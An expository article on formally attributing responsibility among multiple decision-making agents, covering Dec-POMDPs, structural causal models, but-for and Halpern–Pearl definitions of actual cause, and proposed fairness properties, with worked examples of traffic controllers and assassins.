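# Fair responsibility attribution among AI agents in a shared sequence of decisions

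## Agents, trajectories and counterfactuals

Responsibility attribution is the task of working out which of several agents' actions caused a failure and how much each agent contributed to it. The agents may be people, computer programs or both. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long worked on the problem, and computer scientists have formalized it mathematically since the early 2000s. It becomes difficult when the agents act in turn, because each action changes the situation that later agents face. The last agent to act before the failure may have been unable to prevent it, even though it is the obvious suspect.

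*Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical failure of automatic traffic lights. A separate program runs the lights at each junction and detects only nearby traffic. At one junction, a driver waits longer than the operators consider acceptable. The program there may have made a mistake, or a program upstream may have already sent so many cars toward the junction that no setting of its lights would have helped.

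The operators need to know which program is responsible because they will correct, retrain or replace a program based on the answer, and with limited resources they will start with the one that bears the most responsibility. If they wrongly pick the downstream program, they alter a program that did its job, while the fault upstream remains and causes the next long wait. If one of the agents is a person, a wrong answer can also lead to an undeserved penalty. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) gives the example of a car that injures a pedestrian, where the autopilot and the supervising driver may both be responsible.

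### The decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a system is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At every time step the world is in one of a finite number of states, which the agents might not see directly. Each agent receives an observation, which may be incomplete and may differ from the others', and then chooses an action. The combined actions and chance determine the next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and actions. All agents act at every step, but the description also covers turn-taking if "do nothing" is the only option for agents whose turn it is not.

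*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) models the decisions of $n$ agents as a process that starts in a state drawn from a distribution $\sigma$ and runs for $T$ steps. When the agents take the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in state $s$, the process moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s, a, s')$. The probability of the joint observation $o$ in state $s$ is $\Omega(s, o)$.

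Each agent $i$ also has an information state $\iota_i$, which contains everything its policy depends on when it acts. The policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \iota_i)$ gives the probability of each action in that information state, and an update rule $Z_i$ computes the next information state from the current one, the action just taken and the new observation. An information state can hold much less than the agent has observed. In a card game that Triantafyllou and colleagues simulate, it consists of the player's own hand, the prize on offer and whether the player's team is ahead. It does not include the cards that others have already discarded.

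A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run, together with the action each agent took at each step: $\tau = \{(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})\}$ for $t = 0, \dots, T-1$.

### Why transition probabilities do not settle the question

Suppose agent 1 controls an upstream junction and agent 2 controls the next one down. At the first step, agent 1 either releases a column of cars or holds it back. A long queue forms at the lower junction with probability 0.7 if agent 1 releases the cars and 0.2 if it holds them. At the second step, agent 2 sees the queue through a camera and either extends the green light or keeps the standard timing. In the run under study, agent 1 released the cars, the queue was long, agent 2 extended the green light, and a driver still waited too long.

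The transition probabilities alone do not determine the probability that the queue would have been short if agent 1 had held the cars. They give a chance of 0.8 on a fresh occasion, but here the queue turned out long, which is evidence about everything the model treats as chance, such as the number of cars that joined from side streets. The function $P$ contains one distribution for releasing and another for holding, but nothing that relates the chance events under releasing to those that would have occurred under holding.

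Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, make the same distinction in medicine. A doctor can ask what to expect if a patient gets a drug. If the patient takes it and survives, the doctor can then ask a different, retrospective question about what would have happened without it. Malpractice law depends on the retrospective question, since a claimant has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury.

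To answer such questions one needs a structural causal model, in which every event follows from earlier events and a chance term by a fixed equation. Triantafyllou and colleagues, who extend earlier work by Lars Buesing and others on processes with a single agent, rewrite the whole Dec-POMDP in this form:

- The state at time $t$ follows from the previous state and the previous joint action: $S_t = f^S_t(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U_{S_t})$.
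- The joint observation follows from the present state: $O_t = f^O_t(S_t, U_{O_t})$.
- Agent $i$'s information state follows from its new observation, its previous information state and its previous action: $I_{i,t} = f^I_{i,t}(O_{i,t}, I_{i,t-1}, A_{i,t-1}, U_{I_{i,t}})$.
- Agent $i$'s action follows from its information state: $A_{i,t} = f^A_{i,t}(I_{i,t}, U_{A_{i,t}})$.

Each $U$ is an independent chance term. The functions $f$ are deterministic, so all the randomness in the process, including any in the agents' policies, comes from the $U$s. The values of the chance terms in one run are called its context, written $\vec{u}$. The equations and a context together determine exactly one trajectory. The process can always be rewritten in this form.

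### One intervention, step by step

For the two junctions, let every chance term be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The equations, with numbers chosen for illustration, are these:

- The queue is long if $U_{S_1}$ is below 0.7 after a release, or below 0.2 after a hold.
- The camera reports the queue correctly unless $U_O$ is below 0.05. Agent 2's information state is the camera's report.
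- Agent 2 extends the green if $U_A$ is below 0.8 when the report is "long", or below 0.1 when it is "short".
- The driver waits too long if $U_{S_2}$ is below a threshold. For a long queue the threshold is 0.9 with standard timing and 0.5 with an extended green; for a short queue it is 0.1 and 0.05.

Let the context be $U_{S_1} = 0.4$, $U_O = 0.5$, $U_A = 0.6$ and $U_{S_2} = 0.3$. The queue is long after the release because 0.4 is below 0.7, and the camera reports it correctly. Agent 2 extends the green because 0.6 is below 0.8. The driver waits too long because 0.3 is below 0.5.

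An intervention replaces the equation for one action with a fixed value. To see what would have happened if agent 1 had held the cars, we set its action to "hold", keep every other equation and all four chance terms the same, and solve again from the beginning. The queue is now short, since 0.4 is not below 0.2. The camera reports a short queue, agent 2 keeps the standard timing because 0.6 is not below 0.1, and the wait is acceptable because 0.3 is not below 0.1. The result is a counterfactual trajectory. Applying the same procedure to agent 2 gives the last column of the table.

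| | Actual run | Agent 1 set to "hold" | Agent 2 set to "standard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's action | release | hold | release |
| Queue | long | short | long |
| Agent 2's information state | "long" | "short" | "long" |
| Agent 2's action | extend | standard | standard |
| Driver's wait | too long | acceptable | too long |

Agent 2 had only two options, and the driver would have waited too long under either. In this run the failure depended on agent 1. In the middle column, agent 2 also acts differently. The intervention did not change its policy, but the policy is responding to a different report.

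The calculation assumed a known context, but in practice an investigator usually has only the trajectory. Oberst and Sontag describe how to infer the chance terms from what happened and then use them in the altered model. A long queue after a release shows that $U_{S_1}$ was below 0.7. Two sevenths of that range lies below 0.2, so the probability that the queue would have been long even after a hold is about 0.29, compared with 0.2 in a fresh run. This figure depends on the equations as well as the probabilities. If a hold instead led to a long queue when $U_{S_1}$ was above 0.8, every transition probability would stay the same, but the answer would be zero.

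### Event, cause, contingency and witness

The event of interest, $\phi$, is the outcome under investigation. It can be any statement about the run that combines the values of its variables with "and", "or" and "not"; here it is "the driver waits too long". An actual cause of $\phi$ is an action, or a set of actions, that brought $\phi$ about in this particular run according to some stated definition. Triantafyllou and colleagues allow only actions as causes, so their framework treats a camera's misreading as part of the circumstances in which the agents acted, even though it may matter to an engineer.

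Sometimes changing one action changes the outcome only if another action is kept fixed. This happens in the example if the last chance term is 0.07 instead of 0.3. If agent 1 holds the cars, agent 2 sees a short queue and keeps the standard timing, and the driver still waits too long because 0.07 is below 0.1. If agent 1 holds the cars while agent 2's action stays at "extend", the threshold falls to 0.05 and the wait is acceptable. Agent 2's fixed action is a contingency, which means it is part of the test conditions and does not itself count as the cause.

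A witness is the evidence that an action passes such a test. It has three parts: the actions in the contingency, $\vec{W}$; the values at which the test holds them, $\vec{w}'$; and the alternative values for the suspected cause, $\vec{a}'$. For the release of the cars they are agent 2's action, "extend" and "hold". In symbols, let $C^{*}$ be the causal model after interventions have set the suspected actions $\vec{A}$ to $\vec{a}'$ and the actions in $\vec{W}$ to $\vec{w}'$. The witness has to make

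$$(C^{*}, \vec{u}) \models \neg\phi$$

true, which reads: in the altered model, with the context unchanged, the event does not occur. A definition of actual cause is then a procedure that takes the model, the context and the event and returns every pair of a cause and its witness. Definitions differ in which contingencies they permit and in how they separate the cause from the contingency, and those choices can move responsibility from one agent to another.

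### Responsibility, blame and culpability

An agent's degree of responsibility is a number from 0 to 1, computed from the causes of an outcome. It measures the agent's causal contribution given the facts, regardless of what the agent knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use "blame" for a quantity that depends on what the agent believed. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility the action would have across the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability the agent gave each one.

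In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, but nobody knows who has the live bullets. After the volley, the marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

An agent can be uncertain about the facts of the case or about how the world works. A doctor may not know that a patient has high blood pressure, or that a drug is dangerous for such patients. If she had never heard of the side effect, her blame for the patient's death is zero relative to her own beliefs. A lawyer will reply that she should have checked, since the side effect was well documented, and her blame is high relative to the beliefs she would then have had. The formula does not specify which beliefs to use. Chockler and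 Halpern note that different legal theories have used the beliefs the agent had, those it should have had and those it held after the event.

None of this amounts to moral culpability, and Chockler and Halpern are explicit that it does not. Truman, they write, was in part responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but a moral judgement would also have to consider what else he could have done and with what results. Max Kleiman-Weiner and Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, supply some of the missing parts. On their account moral responsibility combines causation with intention and blameworthiness. An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. Blameworthiness starts from $\delta$, the amount by which, in the agent's estimation,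 the action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative. The formula then reduces this according to the extra cost $c$ of the alternative:

$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - c}{N}$$

Here $N$ is a number larger than any cost, and a larger $N$ gives cost less weight. The agent's overall score is the highest value over all alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, $\delta$ is 1. If that sacrifice has a cost of 9 and $N$ is 10, Bob's blameworthiness is 0.1. The authors concede that the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective.

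*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses "blame" in yet another sense, to mean an agent's share of the gap between the best expected performance a team could achieve and the performance of the team's actual policies. This share does not depend on the agents' beliefs. Calling it a "blame score" would avoid confusion with the other senses of "blame".

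Credit assignment, a standard problem in reinforcement learning, resembles responsibility attribution but has a different purpose. It aims to reward each agent's actions in a way that helps the team learn quickly, and a signal that is wrong about a single run may do no harm if it is right on average. An operator about to replace a program because of one failure, however, needs an attribution that is correct for that failure.

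### What "fair" means here

Fairness here means that the attribution method meets a set of formal requirements. A method meets a requirement only if it does so in every process and every run, and a proof or a counterexample can often settle whether it does. The requirements do not concern the treatment of social groups or determine what penalty an agent deserves.

Some definitions restrict which actions may count as causes. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an action may be part of a cause only if its agent has the same information state in the actual run and in the witness case. In the middle column of the table, agent 2's information state has changed from "long" to "short", so a definition with this property could not use that case to make agent 2's action part of a cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues also require that no smaller combination of cause and contingency would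 be sufficient.

Other requirements govern how a method computes the shares. Two requirements in the 2021 work on team performance concern blame scores. The scores must not add up to more than the shortfall they are meant to explain, and an agent must not receive a higher score for adopting a policy that makes the team do better. For single outcomes, an agent should not be able to lower its degree of responsibility by having a policy that would have made further mistakes in the counterfactual case.

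The case for the restrictions on causes rests largely on worked examples in which critics find the results of existing definitions counter-intuitive. In 2023 Triantafyllou was still planning a user study to test whether other people share those intuitions. The restrictions matter in practice because degrees of responsibility are computed from the set of causes. If a definition wrongly counts an action as a cause, an agent can be assigned the wrong degree of responsibility even when the rule for computing shares is sound.

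## But-for causes and the requirement that an agent's information stay the same

The simplest definition of actual cause is the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of "cause in fact" in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test is attractive because it isolates whether the defendant's act made a difference. Courts handle remote or freakish harms separately, under "proximate cause".

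In *Burrage v. United States*, Scalia (2014) applied the but-for test for the US Supreme Court. Burrage had sold heroin to a man who died after a binge on several drugs, and a federal statute set a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the drug sold. Two experts testified that the heroin contributed to the death, but neither could say that the man would have lived without it. The Court held that contributing to the death was not enough. Scalia contrasts this with poison given to a man weakened by several diseases, which is a but-for cause of his death if he would otherwise have lived, even though the diseases played a part.

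Courts make exceptions to the but-for test. If one attacker stabs a man and another shoots him at the same moment, and either wound would have killed him, neither attack is a but-for cause, but the stabber will generally still be liable for homicide. Some courts have replaced the test with a looser one, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but American tort law has been moving back toward but-for. Garmisa (2021) reports that the third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, dropped the substantial-factor test, and that Massachusetts's highest court then adopted but-for as the standard for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

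### The formal definition

Triantafyllou and colleagues carry the test over to sequential decisions with three conditions. A set of actions $\vec{A} = \vec{a}$ is a but-for cause of the event $\phi$ in the model $C$ and context $\vec{u}$ if:

- The actions and the event both happened: $(C, \vec{u}) \models (\vec{A} = \vec{a})$ and $(C, \vec{u}) \models \phi$.
- There are alternative values $\vec{a}'$ for those actions under which the event does not happen: $(C, \vec{u}) \models [\vec{A} \leftarrow \vec{a}']\,\neg\phi$. The square brackets list the interventions.
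- No smaller set would do: changing only some of the actions in $\vec{A}$ to their values in $\vec{a}'$ leaves the event in place.

The last condition excludes actions that don't need to change for the outcome to be avoided. In the traffic example, the wait becomes acceptable if agent 1 holds the cars and agent 2 keeps the standard timing. It also becomes acceptable if agent 1 holds the cars and nobody interferes with agent 2, so agent 1's release of the cars is a but-for cause by itself, and the pair of actions is not.

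Because the definition covers sets of actions, it counts more things as causes than the ordinary legal test does. The stabbing and the shooting together form a but-for cause, since the victim would have lived if neither had happened. A leading treatise on torts had proposed a similar rule for cases where several people's combined conduct is a but-for cause but no one person's conduct is. Scalia noted that as of 1984 no judicial opinion had approved that formulation, and the Court declined to adopt the government's version of it. Sets are hard to avoid in sequential decisions, because an agent's later actions often make up for a change in an earlier one. However, a set can also include actions that don't belong in the cause.

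### The repeated poisoning

In the example that Triantafyllou and colleagues use, a victim dines at time $t$. An assassin can reach the table at $t-2$ and $t-1$, and his policy is to poison the water unless it already contains poison. He poisons it at $t-2$, leaves it alone at $t-1$, and the victim dies.

| | Actual run | First action set to "not poison" | Second action set to "poison" | Both actions set to "not poison" |
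|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | poison | not poison | poison | not poison |
| Water at the second chance | poisoned | clean | poisoned | clean |
| Second action | not poison | poison | poison | not poison |
| Victim | dies | dies | dies | survives |

The victim survives only if an intervention fixes both actions at "not poison". If it fixes only the first, the assassin finds clean water at his second chance and follows his policy of poisoning it. Fixing only the second changes nothing, so the pair is minimal. The but-for cause of the death is therefore that the assassin poisoned the water at $t-2$ and did not poison it at $t-1$.

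This cause is odd because its second half is the one moment at which the assassin did no harm. The intervention on that half is also odd, because it sets the action to the value it already had. It has an effect only because the first intervention leaves the water clean, and the assassin's policy, which produced "not poison" in the actual run, would now produce "poison". The second intervention therefore blocks a poisoning that never took place, and the definition counts the actual "not poison" action as part of the cause.

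The case resembles a standard problem for the but-for test, which Halpern describes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test. The cases differ in that Billy actually threw his rock, whereas the second poisoning is only what the assassin's policy would have led him to do.

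*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), which deals with systems that change continuously as well as in steps, repairs the test by first removing such backups. The procedure replaces the cause with an action that does nothing and checks whether another action then becomes the cause. If one does, it was a pre-empted backup, and the procedure removes it before testing for the effect. Applied to the poisoning, with the assassin's policy left to run, this would remove the second poisoning and leave the first as the cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues reach the same verdict by considering what the assassin knew.

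### Counterfactual Eligibility

Counterfactual Eligibility, as described earlier, keeps an action out of a cause if its agent's information state differs between the actual run and the witness case. To put this formally, let $\iota_{i,t}$ be the information state that agent $i$ actually had at time $t$, and let $C^{*}$ again be the model after all the interventions that a witness specifies. A definition of actual cause has the property if, for every cause and witness that it returns, and for every action $A_{i,t}$ in that cause,

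$$(C^{*}, \vec{u}) \models (I_{i,t} = \iota_{i,t})$$

The assassin's first action meets the requirement, since nothing before it has changed. By his second chance to act, his information has changed from "poisoned" to "clean", so his second action cannot be part of the cause. The but-for definition includes it anyway, which violates the requirement.

Whether an action is eligible depends on the witness. In the traffic example, agent 2's long green light is ineligible when the test makes agent 1 hold the cars, but it is eligible when the test changes only the green light, because the camera still reports a long queue.

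The property is also purely negative, so a definition that never found a cause for anything would satisfy it. Moving the excluded action into the contingency is a further step, and Triantafyllou and Radanovic wrote a separate clause for it when they restated the group's definition in 2023.

### The argument for the property

Triantafyllou and colleagues argue briefly for the property. They reason that changing the assassin's first decision changes the conditions that influence the second, so the second action belongs in the contingency.

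1. An action answers to the information on which the agent took it.
2. A different action taken on different information is not the action under judgement.
3. An intervention on such an action is therefore a condition of the test, and the action belongs in the contingency.

This does not prove that the definition is right, and perhaps nothing could. Halpern writes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) that he knows of no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the "right" one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

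Moral philosophy gives some support to the premise that an action should be judged as a response to the agent's information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, John presses a button and so starts a treadmill with Mary on it. On the usual view, he is to blame only if he was aware that he was doing this, unless his ignorance was itself culpable. But this is a condition on blame, and a degree of responsibility is meant to measure causal contribution whatever the agent knew. John's ignorance doesn't exclude his action from a cause, because he would be just as ignorant in the witness case. A policy specifies an action for each information state, and the run contains only the actions the agent actually took. The premise therefore has to be read more narrowly, to mean only that the information state identifies which action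 we are examining.

Some researchers define responsibility without using policies. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formulation that a responsible person could have done otherwise. It interprets this as having a strategy guaranteed to prevent the outcome however the other agents act. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) makes this precise by defining an agent as responsible for an outcome if it had such a strategy at some decision point on the path actually taken. If a president authorises a nuclear strike and two officers turn their keys, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped it. The assassin is responsible too, because at $t-2$ he could have left the water alone both times, regardless of what he would have done at $t-1$.

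That verdict is right, and reaching it requires no mention of information, so the poisoning case alone does not establish the premise. A variant that Triantafyllou and colleagues do not discuss supports the premise better. Suppose two assassins each have one chance to act, and each has the policy of poisoning the water if it is clean. The first poisons it, and the second leaves it alone because it is already poisoned. The first assassin had no strategy that guaranteed the victim's survival, because the second might have poisoned the water. The second had none either, because the water was already poisoned. Nobody is therefore responsible for the murder under the strategy test. If we sort actions by information instead, the first poisoning is the cause and the second assassin's restraint is the contingency, which seems clearly better.

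In the structural causal model, the second action is one variable whatever the assassin sees, so the but-for definition does not distinguish the two decisions. The premise distinguishes them by information state, but it requires the states to be identical, even in details that don't affect the decision. Suppose the assassin's policy also takes account of whether a guard is in the room, but only when the water is clean. If the water is poisoned in both cases and only the guard's presence differs, the assassin's action is ineligible because his information state has changed, even though he would decide exactly as before.

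Triantafyllou and colleagues do not raise this objection. The best reply is that an information state should contain only what the policy depends on, so a careful modeller will merge states that the policy never distinguishes. The modeller could merge the two states with poisoned water. This reply is only partial, because the verdict then depends on how finely the modeller divided the states. The difficulty is also worst for agents that remember or see everything, which is a problem for the definition built on this property.

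Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the requirement only to actions in the cause, not to those in the contingency. If it also applied to the contingency, the repeated poisoning would have no cause. The victim survives only if something stops the second poisoning, and at that point the assassin would be facing clean water, so the assassin's information would have changed. Holding an action fixed in a contingency does not assign its agent any responsibility, but it can still affect degrees of responsibility, because some rules for computing them count the size of the contingency.

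### Bad dispositions

In the variant, the second assassin was ready to kill and held back only because someone else had acted first. Sorting by information removes him from the cause, and a natural objection is that this excuses him.

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues raise a related objection in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*. They observe that most definitions allow responsibility for an event only if the event actually occurs, and they question that restriction. They are not writing about Counterfactual Eligibility, so applying their point to the second assassin extends it.

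Who caused this death is a separate question from whose policy is dangerous. Triantafyllou distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns one specific run and its outcome, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what one can expect to happen. The second assassin's policy is very dangerous on any forward-looking measure, but it contributed nothing to this death. The law of causation also separates the two questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when one sufficient factor pre-empts another, there is liability for the factor that operated and none for the one it pre-empted.

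The second assassin also remains in the findings, because his action is in the witness. Anyone who reads the witness can see that the victim would have lived only if someone had restrained the second assassin as well. An operator deciding which programs to repair would want to know this but will miss it if they look only at the degrees of responsibility, so this part of the objection stands.

### Agents that change their own information

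The water was poisoned at $t-1$ because the single assassin had poisoned it, so he changed his own information. This does not excuse him, because the cause includes his earlier action. Philosophers call this kind of argument tracing. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, quotes a version on which a person can be responsible for an act that followed inevitably from his character, provided he was responsible for earlier choices that formed it.

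A harder case for this requirement is an agent that deliberately avoids information. Suppose agent 2 in the traffic example can switch off its camera at the first step, and does. A long queue forms, but agent 2 gets no report of it and keeps the standard timing. With the last chance term at 0.7, the driver waits too long under the standard timing and an acceptable time under an extended green. Had the camera been on, agent 2 would have seen the queue and extended the green. Switching the camera off is therefore a but-for cause, and it is eligible because agent 2 has the same information when it makes that choice in both cases. Keeping the standard timing is also an eligible cause, since an intervention on that action alone does not change agent 2's information, so agent 2 gains nothing by avoiding the report.

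Philosophers disagree about what more is needed to blame someone for ignorance. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views. On one, people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they ought to find out more; on the other, they are culpable whenever it stems from a lack of moral concern. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, rejects a prominent form of tracing because he thinks its idea of control is too restrictive. A causal definition doesn't require settling this dispute, because failing to check is an available action in a Dec-POMDP and can be a cause whether or not the agent realised that it should have checked.

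The reply fails when the arrangement was made before the run. If someone built agent 2 without a camera, that choice cannot be a cause, because only actions in the trajectory can be causes. To count it as one, an investigator would have to extend the record back to the design stage and include the designer as an agent.

A further worry, which Triantafyllou and colleagues do not address, is that an agent can make its actions less likely to count as causes by responding to more information. If its policy ignores everything, its information state never changes, and all its actions remain eligible to be causes. If its policy responds to many small details, almost any earlier change will alter its information state and disqualify its later actions. Designers could have reason to exploit this. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*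 (2026) studies agents that weigh the responsibility they may incur against their expected rewards when choosing a strategy. The best defence is for the investigator, rather than the agent's designer, to define the agent's information state and leave out details that do not affect its choices.

### How a misclassified action distorts the shares

In the example with two assassins, the but-for cause contains two actions, the first man poisoning the water and the second man not poisoning it. Under a rule that sets degrees of responsibility by counting each agent's actions in the cause, the two men are equally responsible. Once the second man's action moves to the contingency, the cause contains only the first man's action.

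Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so the second man's undeserved share does not necessarily reduce the first man's. It does if someone uses the degrees to divide a fixed amount, such as a fine or a repair budget. Under the but-for version, the poisoner would then pay half of what he should, and the second man, who left a glass of water alone, would pay the other half.

The same thing happens between teammates in the card game that Triantafyllou and colleagues simulate, where two players bid cards together for a prize in each round. In one five-round game, the team fails to win. One but-for cause combines agent 1's play of a 5 in the first round with agent 0's play of a 2 in the fourth. If both had played a 1 instead, the team would have won. Agent 0's policy is to match the prize whenever it can, so by the fourth round it holds the same cards and sees the same prize whether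 agent 1 opened with a 5 or a 1. Its information can differ only in whether the team is ahead, and that changes because of agent 1's opening. Under Counterfactual Eligibility, agent 0's card therefore becomes a contingency, and that cause consists only of agent 1's opening. Agent 0 still appears in other causes of the same result, so the effect on its overall degree of responsibility depends on how many of them pass the same check and on the rule that combines them.

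## The Halpern–Pearl definition and the requirement of minimal explanations

The but-for test changes the suspected actions and lets everything else respond, so in the repeated poisoning it took a second intervention to keep the assassin away from the clean water. Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a test in which the investigator may also hold some other events fixed. They published versions in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern alone revised the definition in 2015.

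### Pre-emption and frozen facts

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. Allowing sets of actions as causes does not distinguish Suzy from Billy. The bottle stays intact if neither of them throws, so the two throws together form a but-for cause, which includes Billy's throw even though his rock hit nothing.

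A model with only the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, since swapping the names leaves its equations unchanged. Halpern, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, adds two variables, "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits". Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. In the actual run Billy's rock did not hit, and the test holds that fact fixed. If Suzy then does not throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, and holding actual facts fixed cannot make the bottle's breaking depend on his throw.

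Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt the 2015 version to sequential decisions. A set of actions $\vec{A} = \vec{a}$ is an actual cause of $\phi$ if:

- The actions and the event both happened.
- There are alternative values $\vec{a}'$ for those actions, and a (possibly empty) set $\vec{W}$ of other actions, for which the event fails to occur once interventions change $\vec{A}$ to $\vec{a}'$ and freeze every action in $\vec{W}$ at its actual value.
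- No smaller set of actions meets the second condition, whatever alternative values and frozen actions one tries.

If $\vec{W}$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so a single action that is a but-for cause is also a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition. The third condition, like the minimality condition in the but-for definition, covers every choice of alternative values, not just those in $\vec{a}'$.

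The 2001 version lets the contingency take values that never occurred, provided that restoring the suspected cause brings the event back, even when other variables return to their actual values. The 2005 version also requires the event to come back when only part of the contingency is in force. This requirement addresses an example in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading of the gun is a cause of the death, because one may suppose that B shot and C did not. The 2015 version does not allow that supposition, since B did not shoot. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones, so if the 2015 version yields too many causes in some case, the earlier versions do too.

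The adaptation to Dec-POMDPs has a drawback, because Triantafyllou and colleagues allow only actions in a contingency, whereas Halpern can freeze any variable, including "Billy's rock hits". If the throws are the only actions, the test can freeze Billy's throw but not his miss, so the cause is again the pair of throws. Triantafyllou and Radanovic suggest thinking of Suzy as a car's autopilot and Billy as the driver who oversees it. To identify the autopilot alone as the cause, an investigator would have to model the pre-empted step as a separate action that can be frozen, such as the driver pressing a pedal a moment later.

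### Two stories with the same equations

The test applies to the repeated poisoning because the backup is an action. The assassin did not poison the water at $t-1$, so the test can freeze that action at "not poison". If the first action is then also set to "not poison", the victim survives. The first poisoning is therefore a cause by itself, and the pair that the but-for definition returned is no longer minimal. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) presents a version in which a second assassin stands by as a backup, and its model includes her readiness to act. In that model, the first assassin's poisoning is a cause of the death, but the backup's readiness is not.

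In a harder case, called bogus prevention, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would not say that the antidote caused the survival, but it is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, because they let us suppose that the assassin did use the poison. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are. Halpern thinks this "does not seem so unreasonable", although he grants that intuitions may differ.

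Suppose instead that the assassin adds poison only if the antidote is already in the cup, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The bodyguard adds the antidote, the assassin adds the poison, and the victim survives. If the test holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of the survival. Yet without the antidote, there would have been no poison to neutralise. Halpern accepts that this result is counter-intuitive and that none of the three versions of the definition avoids it.

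The result is difficult to avoid because the story has the same equations as a pre-empted poisoning. The antidote corresponds to the first assassin's poison, the obliging assassin's poison to the backup's restraint, and survival to death. A definition that uses only the equations has to treat the two stories alike, which Halpern and Hitchcock call the problem of isomorphism. If the first poisoning caused the death, then the antidote caused the survival. Information states do not separate the stories either, because in both, the first agent's information is the same in the witness case and the second agent's is different.

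### The bodyguard who could not have helped

Triantafyllou and colleagues construct another case, in which normality, Halpern's remedy for the obliging assassin, does not seem to work. A bodyguard who suspects an attack can put an antidote in the victim's water or in his wine. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. An assassin who can poison either drink watches the bodyguard, and his policy is to poison the one without the antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

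| Antidote | Poison | Victim | How the case arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | wine | dies | actual run |
| water | water | survives | only the assassin's action changes |
| wine | water | dies | the bodyguard's action changes and the assassin responds |
| wine | wine | survives | the bodyguard's action changes and the assassin's stays frozen |

The assassin's action is a but-for cause, as the second row shows, but the bodyguard's is not, because the assassin would have switched drinks too. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the test may hold the assassin's choice of the wine fixed, since that is what he actually did. If the bodyguard then puts the antidote in the wine, the victim lives, as the last row shows. A single action is always minimal, so the bodyguard's choice of the water and the assassin's poisoning of the wine are each a cause of the death.

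Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. But Suzy had no control over whether the bottle broke either, so this cannot be the whole objection. They also observe, more usefully, that the frozen action in this test is itself a cause of the death. Changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim, so a test that involves both men is larger than necessary. The definition's third condition does not rule out such a test because it applies only to the actions in the cause, not to those in the contingency.

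### Actual Cause-Witness Minimality

The property that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose extends the minimality condition to the contingency. A definition satisfies Actual Cause-Witness Minimality if, whenever it returns a cause $\vec{A}$ under a contingency on the actions $\vec{W}$, it returns no cause $\vec{A}'$ under a contingency on $\vec{W}'$ such that

$$\vec{A}' \cup \vec{W}' \subsetneq \vec{A} \cup \vec{W}$$

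The frozen values in the smaller combination may differ from those in the larger one. In the bodyguard's case, the cause and contingency together contain his action and the assassin's. The assassin's action alone, with an empty contingency, is already a cause, so the larger combination violates the property. The bodyguard's action is a cause only through that combination, so once it is removed, his action no longer counts as a cause. The but-for definition satisfies the property automatically because its contingencies are always empty.

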